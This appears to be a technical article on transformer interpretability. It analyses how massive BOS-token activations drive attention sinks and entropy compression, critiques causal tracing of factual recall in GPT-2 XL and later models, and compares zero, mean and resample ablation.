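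The squared singular values add up to $M+R$. With $c=M/R$, dividing by this total gives a lower bound on the top direction's share:

$$p_1\;\ge\;\lambda=\frac{c+\kappa}{c+1}.$$

A bound on the entropy follows. Once the top direction holds its share, the entropy is highest when the remaining directions divide the rest equally. If there are $r$ directions in all, then

$$H(X)\;\le\;-\lambda\log\lambda-(1-\lambda)\log(1-\lambda)+(1-\lambda)\log(r-1).$$

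The lower bound $\lambda$ can replace the true share as long as $\lambda$ is at least $1/r$, because above $1/r$ a larger top share can only lower this maximum.

Take a text with 100 ordinary tokens of norm 1 and a first token of norm 100. Then $M=10{,}000$, $R=100$ and $c=100$. Even if no other token aligns with the first, the top direction's share is at least $100/101\approx0.990$. With at most 101 directions, the entropy is at most

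$$0.014+0.066+0.066\approx0.146\text{ bits}.$$

This is 0.022 of the 6.66-bit maximum, close to the 0.02 that Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report for intact Llama. If the first token had a norm of 1,000, the entropy would be at most 0.002 bits, or 0.0003 of the maximum. On a text of about this length, the reported entropy fits a norm ratio near 100 much better than one near 1,000, whichever unit they used.

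The strength of the effect depends on the number of tokens in the text, because $c$ compares one token with the sum of all the others. If the first token's vector is 100 times as long as each of 10,000 others, $c$ is 1, and the theorem guarantees the top direction only half of the total. Entropies from a 100-token text and a 10,000-token text are therefore not comparable, even with the same model and BOS vector.

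The bounds are loose in the early layers of Pythia 410M, before the large vector exists. In layers 5 to 15 they nearly coincide with the measured values, averaged over 100 texts from RedPajama, a public training dataset. In those layers, the largest squared singular value, the squared BOS norm and the total for the whole matrix are almost equal. So even without an ablation, we can tell that the length of the BOS token's vector accounts for nearly all of the entropy dip in that model.

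### An outcome that contains the ablated vector

This close match is in a sense evidence that massive activations cause the compression, as Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues conclude. But it also means that the ablation was almost certain to raise the entropy, because the measure includes the BOS row, which the ablation shortened.

This is easiest to see when $x_0$ is perpendicular to the other rows. The singular values of $X$ are then $\lVert x_0\rVert$ together with those of $X_{-0}$, the matrix without its first row. Writing $w=M/(M+R)$ for the first row's share and $h(w)=-w\log w-(1-w)\log(1-w)$, the entropy splits into

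$$H(X)=h(w)+(1-w)\,H(X_{-0}).$$

In the example, $w$ is about 0.99, so the entropy of the 100 ordinary tokens is multiplied by only about 0.01 in the full entropy. If all of these tokens pointed in the same direction, the full entropy would be 0.080 bits. If they were all perpendicular to one another, it would be 0.146 bits. Their arrangement can therefore change the full entropy by less than 0.07 bits.

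Suppose that an ablation shortens the first token's vector from length 100 to 2 and leaves the other tokens unchanged. The first row's share falls to about 4%. If the others are all perpendicular, the entropy jumps from 0.146 to 6.62 bits, because the first token no longer dominates the measure, which now depends almost entirely on the other tokens.

In Llama, this happens at the end of layer 0, where no other position has changed yet, so any change in entropy comes only from the edited row. In later layers the other tokens change too and could account for part of the change in entropy, but the entropy of the full matrix doesn't show how much.

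The ablation shows that the layer-0 MLP, rather than another component, makes the row long in Llama, and that no later layer restores its length when that MLP's output is removed. Neither result was guaranteed, but the norm plot already establishes both, and the entropy curve adds little.

The distinction matters because many researchers take low entropy to describe the tokens in general. *Variable-Width Transformers* (2026), for example, finds near-zero normalised entropy in the middle layers of a standard model and infers that its token representations have collapsed into a low-rank subspace. That doesn't follow if a single row with a large norm produces the low value. In their theory of how models use depth, Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues propose that compression explains why simple classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors do best on those from the middle layers, since such tasks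 need only a few dimensions. This explanation requires the content tokens themselves to occupy fewer dimensions, and the entropy of the full matrix provides almost no evidence about whether they do.

The same problem can arise with any outcome that pools over positions, such as the average norm, the average similarity between tokens, or the variance along a principal component. Delisle and Tan (2026) describe a similar problem in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a model's internal vectors from a small number of learned features. For Qwen2.5 7B, their autoencoders explained 99.96% of the total variance. Nearly all of that variance lay along one direction, and the same autoencoders failed to explain 33% of the variance outside it.

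We can compute how much of an ablation's effect is forced without running the model again. We take the vectors recorded in the intact run, subtract the deleted write from the first row at each later layer, and recompute the entropy. This gives the direct effect as defined earlier, with all later writes held fixed. If the recomputed entropy matches that of the real ablated run, the model's response contributed nothing to the result. The subtraction works in the middle layers but not near the end, because a late write cancels the massive activation.

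### Recomputing the entropy without the first token

A more informative check leaves out the first row and computes $H(X_{-0})$ at every layer, in both the intact and the ablated model. The result could go one of several ways:

- If $H(X_{-0})$ is high in the intact model and the ablation barely changes it, the other tokens were never compressed, and the valley is a fact about the length of one vector.
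- If it is low in the intact model and rises under ablation, the other tokens really do bunch together and the BOS write causes it, presumably through attention. This would be a much more interesting result than the published one.
- If it is low in both, something else compresses the other tokens.

No published study appears to report this comparison for an ablated model. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues report the entropy of the full matrix, as did Skean and colleagues before them.

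Delisle and Tan come closest, though they used intact models. They collected vectors from the middle layer of each model over millions of tokens of Wikipedia text and measured what share of the variance lies along the first principal component, the direction along which the vectors vary most. In Llama 3.1 8B, the share was 97%. When they left out the first position of each text, the share fell to 3%. In Qwen2.5 7B, leaving out the first position made almost no difference, and the share remained at 99.7%.

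For Llama, this suggests that the compression is almost entirely a property of the first token, but it doesn't fully provide the missing check. Delisle and Tan pool tokens from many texts, while the entropy describes one text at a time, and tokens within a text may resemble one another more than tokens from different texts do. They also subtract the average vector before measuring variance, which would remove any large component shared by all ordinary tokens. The entropy of the raw matrix would still register that component as compression. If the ablated Llama's entropy of 0.4 to 0.5 is a fraction of the maximum, it is low enough to allow for either effect, since the example above would have reached 0.99 with perpendicular tokens.

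The Qwen result is harder to reconcile with the ablation. If one direction dominates even without the first position, then in Qwen2.5 some other tokens must also have very long vectors, or all tokens must vary along a shared direction. Yet deleting two MLP writes at BOS alone decompressed Qwen2 7B. The results may differ because the models are different versions, or because a short mathematics problem contains fewer tokens with very long vectors than a Wikipedia article. Computing $H(X_{-0})$ for Qwen2 on both kinds of text would help distinguish these explanations.

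### The sink result and its exception

The attention result doesn't have this problem. Only BOS's attention to itself is fixed in advance, and it adds just 0.01 to the sink score in a text of 100 tokens. The rest of the score depends on how the queries of other tokens match the BOS key, and the algebra doesn't require those tokens to stop attending to BOS once its vector is short.

Removing the layer-0 MLP's output at BOS in Llama lowers the sink rate from at least 0.85 to 0, so this output is necessary for the sink, with a necessity score of 1, the highest possible. The drop is too large for the choice of threshold alone to explain, although individual heads could still give BOS 25% of their attention, much more than it would get from an even split over a long text.

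It also remains open where the attention went. It might have spread over the whole text, or it might have settled on another token, such as the second one. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues devised a measure that could tell the difference. For a head with attention weights $\alpha_{ij}$ on $T$ tokens, let $s_j=\frac1T\sum_i\alpha_{ij}$ be the share of all attention that token $j$ receives. Their concentration score is

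$$C=1+\frac{1}{\log T}\sum_j s_j\log s_j,$$

which is 1 when a single token receives everything and 0 when all tokens receive equal shares. It doesn't matter which token is the sink. In intact Pythia 410M, the score picked out a head that concentrates on a token other than BOS. Their ablation results give only the sink rate at BOS, however. If $C$ stayed high in the ablated Llama, the right conclusion would be that the write determines where the sink is, and not whether there is one.

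In Pythia 410M, deleting the writes in layers 5 to 7 removed the massive activation and the compression but not the sinks. Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues say that the causes of sinks may differ between models and mention the many architectural differences between Pythia and the others, but they don't test which difference is responsible.

One possible explanation is that attention heads need only a recognisable direction in the BOS vector, because normalisation prevents them from responding to its length as such. A huge write in a few coordinates guarantees such a direction, but in Pythia the other layers' writes at BOS might be distinctive enough without it. This would fit with the sinks that Shangwen Sun and colleagues found in retrained models without massive activations. One could test this by comparing the BOS keys in the intact and ablated runs. If the keys still match the other tokens'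 queries after the deletion, the heads never relied on the large vector.

The paper's title calls sinks and compression two sides of the same coin, and its summary of contributions says that removing massive activations eliminates compression and reduces sinks. Compression disappeared in all three models, but the theorem makes that result almost inevitable. The reduction in sinks, which could easily have gone either way, occurred in Llama and Qwen but not in Pythia. This is decent evidence that some models depend on the large vector for their sinks. It is also evidence against a single mechanism for both effects in every model, since Pythia kept its sinks after losing compression.

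### Controls and limits

The ablation results include the most important check, the BOS norm after the deletion. They also show each outcome layer by layer, which avoids the averaging problem described earlier, and they cover single stages as well as all stages together in the models where the vector builds up gradually. Several comparisons are missing:

- **The same MLP at another token.** If deleting the layer-0 write at an ordinary token also weakened the sink, the effect would not be specific to BOS.
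- **Another MLP at BOS.** This would show whether the sink depends on the large write in particular or whether losing any early write at that position disrupts it.
- **The model's loss.** A sink that vanishes while the model still predicts text well means something different from a sink that vanishes because the model has broken down.
- **The number of texts.** The paper doesn't state how many texts the ablation curves average over. This hardly matters for the BOS norm, but it does for the sink rate and the entropy.

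An older experiment by Cancedda shows the value of such comparisons. Cancedda found that the large BOS vector in Llama 2 13B lies almost entirely in "dark" directions, the 5% of directions with the least influence on the output scores. Cancedda removed these directions from the residual stream after a given layer and measured the loss on 405 texts. Removing them at BOS alone made predictions much worse. Swapping the dark components between texts, position by position, didn't produce the same sharp damage. The swap altered every token except BOS, whose vector is the same in all texts. In the early and middle layers, removing random directions was also less harmful than removing dark ones.

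Those comparisons tie the damage to one position and one set of directions, which the newer ablation doesn't do. But Cancedda measured the loss, so the link to sinks is less direct than in an experiment that measures attention. Repeating the swap and the random-direction comparison while measuring the sink rate would combine the strengths of the two studies.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues note that their causal claims rest on selected layers in a few model families, and that models without a BOS token, or with other ways of encoding position, may behave differently. They also note that the theorem assumes a single long row, while real models can have several, but they argue that this changes little because a few long rows would still confine the matrix to a few directions. Two equally long, perpendicular rows would keep the entropy near 1 bit instead of near 0. If the long rows share the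 same massive coordinates, as they do in Llama 2 7B, they point in similar directions and behave much like a single row.

Gemma 7B is a harder case for the claim that an early MLP write causes compression. In this model, the other tokens shrink instead of BOS growing. The theorem still applies because it depends only on $c=M/R$, which also rises when $R$ falls. But although compression occurs, there is no large MLP write at BOS to delete. To test the cause, an experimenter would have to find the writes that cancel most of the other tokens' embeddings and remove them at every position except the first.

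## Worked case: the last subject token in factual recall

The large vector at BOS is the same for every text, but most of what an MLP writes depends on the input. Factual recall is the best-studied example. Given the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model from 2019, continues with "Seattle". Its tokenizer splits "Needle" into "Need" and "le", so "le" is the last token of the subject. Because of the causal mask, it is also the first position where the whole name is available. The claim being tested is that MLPs at this position supply the fact by writing information about the Space Needle, which attention later carries to the end of the prompt.

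### Causal tracing

The claim goes back to Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, who tested it with a form of activation patching that they called causal tracing. It takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, the model processes the prompt and the experimenter stores every state and every write.
2. In the corrupted run, the experimenter adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings. The model loses much of its information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
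3. In the restored run, the noise stays, but the experimenter puts back one clean value at one position and lets the later layers compute from there.

If $P_*(o)$ is the probability of the correct answer $o$ in the corrupted run, the indirect effect of the restored value is

$$\text{IE}=P_{*,\,\text{restored}}(o)-P_*(o).$$

On 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL gets right, the noise lowered the average probability of the answer from 27.0% to 8.5%. Restoring the whole state at the last subject token recovered the most at layer 15, where it regained 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of the loss. Restoring only the MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring only the attention outputs recovered 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

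A restored state can recover the answer for two different reasons. It may already contain the fact, or it may only identify the subject clearly enough for later MLPs to supply the fact. To separate these, Meng and colleagues restored the clean state at position $p$ as before, but held all later MLP writes at $p$ at their corrupted values $m_{*,p}^{(k)}$:

$$\text{IE}_{\text{severed}}(\ell)=P_*\big(o \,\big|\, x_p^{(\ell)}\ \text{clean},\; m_p^{(k)}=m_{*,p}^{(k)}\ \text{for all } k\ge\ell\big)-P_*(o)$$

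The difference between $\text{IE}$ and $\text{IE}_{\text{severed}}$ is the part of the recovery that depends on those MLPs. For states in the lowest layers, nearly all of the recovery depended on them. For states in higher layers, severing the MLPs made little difference, presumably because the MLPs below had already added what was needed. Severing attention instead did not produce this pattern. The severing results are much better evidence for the MLPs' role than restoration alone, since they show that restoring a clean early state recovers little without the MLPs.

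The last subject token isn't always the right place to intervene, though. For "Windows Media Player", the decisive token was "Windows", and for "Mitsubishi Electric" it was "Mitsubishi". Ablating only the last subject token will have little effect on such prompts, even when an MLP one or two tokens earlier supplies the fact.

### Deleting the writes in an intact run

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, dispensed with the noise. They ran ordinary prompts and set the MLP writes at the last subject token to zero in ten consecutive layers:

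$$m_p^{(k)}=0\quad\text{for } k=\ell,\dots,\min(\ell+9,\,L-1)$$

They then did the same with the attention writes. As the outcome they used the attributes rate, which measures how many words related to the subject can be decoded from its state. To compute it, they multiplied the state by the model's output matrix, as if it were the final layer, and took the set $\mathcal T$ of the 50 highest-scoring tokens. They compared these with a set $\mathcal A_s$ of about 1,150 tokens from Wikipedia paragraphs that mention the subject, with common words removed:

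$$\text{attributes rate}=100\%\times\frac{|\mathcal T\cap\mathcal A_s|}{|\mathcal T|}$$

For the subject "Iron Man", the top tokens at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL include "Marvel", "Ultron" and "Stark". In the intact model, the share of the top 50 tokens that are related to the subject rises with depth to nearly 50%. Cancelling early MLP outputs reduced this share at layer 40 by about 88% on average, while cancelling attention outputs reduced it by less than 30%. If the intact share is 50%, an 88% reduction leaves about 3 related tokens in the top 50 instead of 25. GPT-J, a 28-layer model with parallel sublayers, showed a similar pattern.

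The attributes rate has some of the same weakness as the entropy in the first-token case. The state at layer 40 is a sum that includes the deleted MLP outputs, so part of the drop may come simply from removing them from the sum. The attention knockout is a useful comparison because it also deletes terms from the sum but lowers the rate much less.

A bigger limitation is that a high attributes rate doesn't mean the subject's state contains the answer to the question. Geva and colleagues found that the answer's average rank in that state was about 1,000 when attention extracted it, far outside the top 50. They needed a separate experiment to connect the attributes rate to the answer. When they gave later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer, before the MLPs had enriched it, attention produced the correct answer up to 50% less often.

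Attention also does more than copy information. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 XL prompts, at least one attention write at the last token had the answer as its top-scoring token. In 30.2% of these extractions, the weights of some head already linked the subject to the answer. So the MLPs don't supply the fact alone. They build a state rich in information about the subject, and attention selects the answer from it, sometimes using associations stored in its own weights.

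### Why a window of layers, and what it costs

Meng and colleagues restored MLP outputs in windows of ten layers because restoring a single layer's output had almost no effect. They took this as a sign that the information builds up gradually. If so, finding no effect from deleting one MLP's output is only weak evidence that the MLP doesn't contribute. If five MLPs each add 1 unit towards "Seattle" and 3 units are enough to produce that answer, deleting any one MLP's output leaves the answer unchanged.

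The cost is that ten layers are about a fifth of GPT-2 XL. Suppose that the effects $e_k$ of individual layers simply add up. The effect of a window starting at layer $\ell$ is then $E_\ell=\sum_{k=\ell}^{\ell+9}e_k$, and neighbouring windows differ by

$$E_\ell-E_{\ell+1}=e_\ell-e_{\ell+10}.$$

Moving the window by one layer therefore compares two layers that are ten apart. If only one layer mattered, the plot would show a plateau ten layers wide, which looks just like a process spread over many layers.

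In practice, the effects of restoring single layers don't sum to the effect of restoring them together. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, restored MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL jointly and one layer at a time. With windows of 3, 5 and 10 layers, the peak effect of joint restoration was 1.40, 1.75 and 1.59 times the sum of the single-layer effects. They suggest that several layers may compute something together, or that joint restoration keeps corrupted information from re-entering between the restored layers. They recommend trying single layers first and using a window only if the single-layer effects are small.

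Two other choices, how to corrupt the subject and how to measure the effect, mattered at least as much. When Zhang and Nanda replaced the subject with another one ("The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower") instead of adding noise, the MLP peak was between a fifth and half as high. With swapped subjects, the last subject token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the middle subject tokens when measured by the answer's probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by the difference in logits between the two answers. With noise and logit differences, the ratio was 0.77, so the middle tokens had the larger effect. Zhang and Nanda don't conclude that the noise results are illusory, but the sharp peak at the last subject token is clearly due in part to the method.

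### Does the traced layer show where to edit?

Meng and colleagues also tried to confirm their account by editing the model. Their method, ROME, changes the output matrix of one MLP so that the input for "Space Needle" produces a vector that leads to a new answer, such as "Paris". Edits worked best at the last subject token in the middle layers, and generalised best at layer 18, close to where the traces peaked. These results seemed to show that tracing had found where the model stores its facts.

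That agreement was between averages. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) checked it fact by fact in GPT-J. If tracing finds where a fact is stored, an edit at a given layer should work better for facts with a larger tracing effect there. Across 652 facts, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

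Edits succeeded more than 96% of the time on average at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation to predict among those layers, and the last layer probably accounts for much of the 94.7%. But Hase and colleagues got similar results when they measured how well edits carried over to paraphrases, when they used GPT-2 XL, and when they located facts by zeroing representations instead of restoring them. That last result means the objection also applies to ablations.

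Their explanation is that tracing measures where the model carries a fact during a run, while editing measures where a change to the weights can override it. Suppose three MLPs add 1, 6 and 1 units towards "Seattle". An ablation correctly picks out the second. But an editor can make any of the three add 20 units towards "Paris", and the edit will work equally well in each. On this view, the editing results neither refute nor confirm the tracing results. Hase and colleagues found a closer link when the edit had to restore the true answer on a noised prompt, which is almost the same task as tracing. Even then, the tracing effect explained only an additional 3% of the variance.

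Later work mostly supports the objection. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites a follow-up in other models, in which the edited layer again predicted an edit's success better than tracing did, and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the traced layer changes with the wording. Three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave layers 16, 12 and 20.

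The best counter-evidence comes from *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), where layers chosen by tracing in Gemma 3 beat the last three layers on four of five measures. But most of the margins were under half a point, and the last layers are a weak baseline because Hase and colleagues had already found that the final layer was the exception. Researchers still use tracing to choose layers, as *Moir* (2026) does for six model configurations.

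### Replications in newer models

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated both kinds of experiment in 17 models. In the GPT and Llama families, restoring early MLP writes at the last subject token generally had a large effect, as in the original work. In Qwen models, restoring early attention writes had a large effect too. They then severed the layers where each module's effect was most concentrated and measured how much of the restoration effect disappeared:

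| Model | Effect lost with MLPs severed | Effect lost with attention severed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 69.5% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 89.4% | 10.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 83.6% | 8.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 83.6% | −0.1% |

By this test, the MLPs are as important in Qwen as in Llama. But when Choe and colleagues zeroed the attention outputs of five consecutive layers at the last subject token, starting in the early layers, Qwen's output contained far fewer words related to the subject. They conclude that Qwen recalls facts more through early attention than through MLPs, and that severing fails to block attention properly because information can take other paths.

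Another explanation fits both results. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022), a sequel to the original tracing study, also found that restoring the earliest attention writes in GPT-J had a strong effect, while severing attention had little. It suggests that early attention assembles the subject's name from its tokens. Zeroing that attention would then leave the MLPs without a recognisable subject, even if they store the facts. The knockout shows that early attention is necessary in Qwen, but not that it stores the facts.

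Later studies have replicated the token position more consistently than the layer. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules instead of simple facts and again found the strongest effects at the last subject token, in GPT-J, Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models. In GPT-J, however, the effects peaked in layers 2 to 4 for formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule, and in layers 13 to 15 for specific instances of it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) traced factual recall to early-to-middle MLPs at the same token in models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and an MLP knockout gave a consistent result.

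The multilingual results are more mixed. In *How Do Multilingual Language Models Remember Facts?*, Fierro, Foroutan and colleagues (2024) found the early MLP effect in EuroLLM and mT5 but not in XGLM, even for English prompts. Late MLPs at the end of the prompt also mattered in all three models. The researchers then moved last-token states between prompts in different languages and showed that the subject's representation is largely independent of language, while the extraction of the answer is not.

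Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Paths Not Taken*, decoded the middle layers of Llama 3.2 3B on Japanese prompts. When the model answered correctly, the English answer typically appeared first, and the Japanese answer replaced it only in the last layers. In 21.7% of the failures, the model reached the right English answer but never translated it into Japanese. An experimenter who ablates subject MLPs on non-English prompts should therefore track the English answer as well, or a failed translation will look like failed recall.

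Some facts also bypass the subject token. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied four open models on questions whose answer depends on a year. It found two routes to the answer. One ran through the last subject token, and in the other, MLPs at the final position used the year directly to favour the right answer. For most questions, the models used both routes and their contributions added up, so deleting the MLP outputs at the subject would remove only part of the model's support for the answer.

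Overall, there is good evidence that factual recall in many models, though probably not all, depends heavily on early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. There is only weak evidence that any one of those MLPs holds a particular fact.

### What changes from the first-token case

Removing one MLP's output is a clear test at the BOS token, but it may show no effect at the last subject token because many layers contribute to recall there. The last subject token's position also has to be found for each prompt, since it depends on how the tokenizer splits the name.

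The outcome is cleaner, though. The model computes the probability of "Seattle" from the state at the last token of the prompt, and the deleted MLP output isn't a term in that state, so no theorem like the one about entropy guarantees the result in advance.

The main advantage of this case is that a counterfactual prompt exists. At BOS, swapping in the MLP output from another text changes nothing. For the Eiffel Tower, an experimenter can insert the MLP outputs from "The Colosseum is in" at the last subject token. If these MLPs supply the location, the answer should move from "Paris" towards "Rome". This prediction is much more specific than a general decline in accuracy, which almost any serious damage to the model could cause. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) uses a related outcome, the logit of the true answer minus that of a chosen false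 one, such as Virginia minus Milan for the location of a Virginia road.

The two cases can also overlap. If a prompt has no BOS token and starts with a one-token subject, the last subject token is at position 0, where the attention sink usually forms. Deleting its MLP writes may remove both the facts about the subject and the vector that many heads use as a sink. Geva and colleagues noticed a related problem when they blocked the last token from attending to the subject. Blocking reduced the answer's probability by up to 60%, but by only up to 40% when they left attention to the first position intact. Starting every prompt with a BOS token, or with a few words before the subject, separates the two effects.

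## Choosing what replaces the MLP's output

An experimenter can remove an MLP's output by replacing it with zeros, its average over many texts, its value on one other text, or a constant found by optimisation. Each replacement removes a different part of the output, and on the same model one can destroy performance while another has no effect.

### The average and the deviation

Let $m_p(x)$ be the MLP's output at position $p$ on text $x$, and let $\mathcal D$ be the collection of texts in the experiment. The output is the sum of its average over $\mathcal D$ and a deviation specific to this text:

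$$m_p(x)=\bar m_p+\delta_p(x),\qquad \bar m_p=\mathbb E_{x'\sim\mathcal D}\,[m_p(x')]$$

If $x'$ is another text drawn at random, the three standard replacements change the residual stream by

$$\text{zero: } -\bar m_p-\delta_p(x),\qquad \text{mean: } -\delta_p(x),\qquad \text{resample: } \delta_p(x')-\delta_p(x)$$

Zero ablation removes both the MLP's average output and this text's deviation from that average, so it tests whether the model needs any output from the MLP. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, so it tests whether the model needs the part specific to this text. Resample ablation keeps the average but replaces the deviation with another text's, so it tests whether the output has to come from this text. It can also push the model towards the other text's answer, as when outputs from a text about the Colosseum replace those from a text about the Eiffel Tower.

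The changes also differ in size. If $V$ is the average squared length of the output's deviation from its mean $\bar m_p$, the average squared length of the change is $\lVert\bar m_p\rVert^2+V$ for zero ablation, $V$ for mean ablation and $2V$ for resample ablation. If $\bar m_p$ has length 10 and $V=4$, these are 104, 4 and 8. In this example, 100 of the 104 for zero ablation comes from removing the mean output, which is the same on every text.

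Which information counts as constant depends on the texts used for the average. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) discusses prompts like "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". In a dataset made only of such prompts, the next word is always a name, so the average includes the information that a name comes next. Mean ablation keeps that information and tests how the model selects the right name. Zero ablation also tests how the model predicts that a name should come next. Similarly, averaging over landmarks would keep the information at the Space Needle's token that it is a landmark, while averaging over all kinds of subjects would remove most of that information.

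The average also needs enough texts at every position. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, computed a separate average for each position from 20,000 prompts of varying length. If one prompt is longer than all the others, the average at its last token is just the MLP's output on that prompt, so mean ablation removes nothing there. To avoid this, they pooled all positions beyond the length of the shortest prompt.

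### A constant output at the first token

With a fixed BOS token, the deviation $\delta_0(x)$ is zero, so mean and resample ablation at BOS replace the MLP's output with itself. So if the sink survives mean ablation there, that is no evidence about its cause. If either ablation changes the logits by more than rounding error, the code has a bug or a BOS token is missing.

If the average is taken over positions as well as texts, and the texts are 100 tokens long, it contains about 1% of the large BOS vector. Using this average at BOS shrinks that vector about a hundredfold, which is close to deleting it. Using it at any other token adds a small copy of the vector there.

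Miller and colleagues describe a close parallel in a tiny transformer whose weights come from a compiler instead of training. At each position, the model outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, carries only position information, which is the same for every input. Resample ablation preserves this information, so the connection looks unnecessary, but zero ablation removes it, which makes the connection look essential. An earlier study used resample ablation to test three automatic methods for finding the important connections, but scored them against the list that is correct for zero ablation, and none fully matched it. When Miller and colleagues scored them against the list for resample ablation, all three matched it perfectly.

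Li and Janson leave position 0 untouched even in their zero ablations. They want to measure how much information about the text a component supplies, and the output at position 0 supplies none because it is constant. They regard the BOS position as a structural part of the model, which attention heads may read when no other token gives a strong signal. This is reasonable for their purpose, but an MLP whose only function was to write the large BOS vector would get an importance score of zero.

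Without a BOS token, the first token varies between texts, and so does the MLP's output there. The massive activation may not be at position 0 either. *House of Cards* shows an example from Mistral 7B where it appears at the first full stop, and adding BOS moves it to the start. Since the position of the first full stop varies between texts, averaging the output at each position would mix texts that have the massive activation there with texts that don't.

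While keeping BOS in the input, the experimenter can test whether the MLP's constant output vector there matters by deleting it, scaling it, or replacing it with the same MLP's output at another position. An ordinary token's output is a useful substitute because this MLP does produce it, and it has the usual length. If the sink disappears after this swap, it depended on something particular to the BOS output, not just on the presence of some MLP output at that position.

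### Massive activations set to zero or to their mean

In the best-known comparison of zero and mean replacement, from early 2024, Mingjie Sun and colleagues applied both to the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B and 13B. They intervened once, on the residual stream right after the layer where these values first appear, and let the rest of the model run. They replaced only the few massive coordinates, without changing the rest of the MLP's output. They computed the means from 100 long texts.

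They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token (lower is better), and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks:

| Massive activations | 7B: perplexity on WikiText | 7B: accuracy | 13B: perplexity on WikiText | 13B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
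| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Random guessing would score about 40% on this mix of two-option and four-option tasks, so zeroing at most four numbers left the 7B model with no measurable ability on them.

The two replacements differ so much because massive activations are nearly constant. In the 7B model, the largest averaged 2,557 with a standard deviation of 141, and in the 13B model −1,278 with a standard deviation of 15. Setting the value to its mean typically changes it by about 5% in the 7B model and 1% in the 13B model, and RMSNorm removes most of that change from later layers' inputs. Setting it to zero changes it by 100%. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as fixed but essential biases, meaning the models need the values but not their variation from text to text.

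In a comparison, zeroing the same number of coordinates of roughly median size did no harm. That is weak evidence that the massive coordinates are special, because a median value is about 0.2, and zeroing it is a change more than 10,000 times smaller than zeroing a massive one. The performance measures also can't show whether the models collapsed because they lost their sinks or because later layers received a state unlike any that occurred in training.

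*A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* repeated the test in 2025 on many more models, this time with BOS tokens. Setting massive activations to their means again changed almost nothing, but the effect of zeroing them varied enormously:

| Model | Perplexity on WikiText, unchanged | Set to zero |
|---|---|---|
| OPT 6.7B | 10.99 | 10.99 |
| Phi-4 14B | 6.08 | 6.23 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 7.09 |
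| Falcon 7B | 10.89 | 109.65 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.13 | 8,977 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 18,441 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 4.99 | 26 million |

The study used separate means for the first position and for all later ones. With BOS at the first position, the mean there equals the original value, so replacing one with the other could not have had an effect. Only the replacements of massive activations at other tokens, such as full stops, tested the claim about constancy.

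The study concludes that not all massive activations are essential, and finds no clear way to predict which ones are. It notes a weak tendency for the damage to be worse in models where the values appear abruptly, stay flat and then vanish abruptly. This may be because the experiment zeroes the values only where they first appear. In a model like OPT, where they build up over many layers, later MLPs can keep adding to them, so the intervention may remove only the first part. Plotting the values after the intervention would show whether they had actually been eliminated.

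### Scaling instead of deleting

Scaling multiplies the MLP's output by a factor $s$ between 1 (the intact model) and 0 (deletion). At BOS, normalisation makes the result far from proportional. Take the earlier example of 100 ordinary tokens with perpendicular vectors of length 1. Let the BOS vector consist of an MLP output of length 100 and a remainder of length 1, perpendicular to that output and to all the other tokens. If nothing else in the model responds, scaling has these effects:

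| Scale $s$ | Cosine between the BOS vector and the MLP's output | Entropy of all tokens (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.15 |
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.49 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 4.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.71 | 6.65 |
| 0 | 0 | 6.66 |

The cosine measures how much of the normalised vector still points along the MLP's output. At a tenth of the original scale, the entropy has mostly recovered, but later sublayers still receive almost the same input at BOS. If attention sinks depend only on the direction of that input, they should persist at $s=0.1$ even though the compression has largely gone. Running Llama 3 8B at this scale could therefore separate the sinks from the compression, which disappear together under full deletion. Factors such as 0.9 and 0.8 would reveal little about the sink, so spacing the factors by powers of ten is better.

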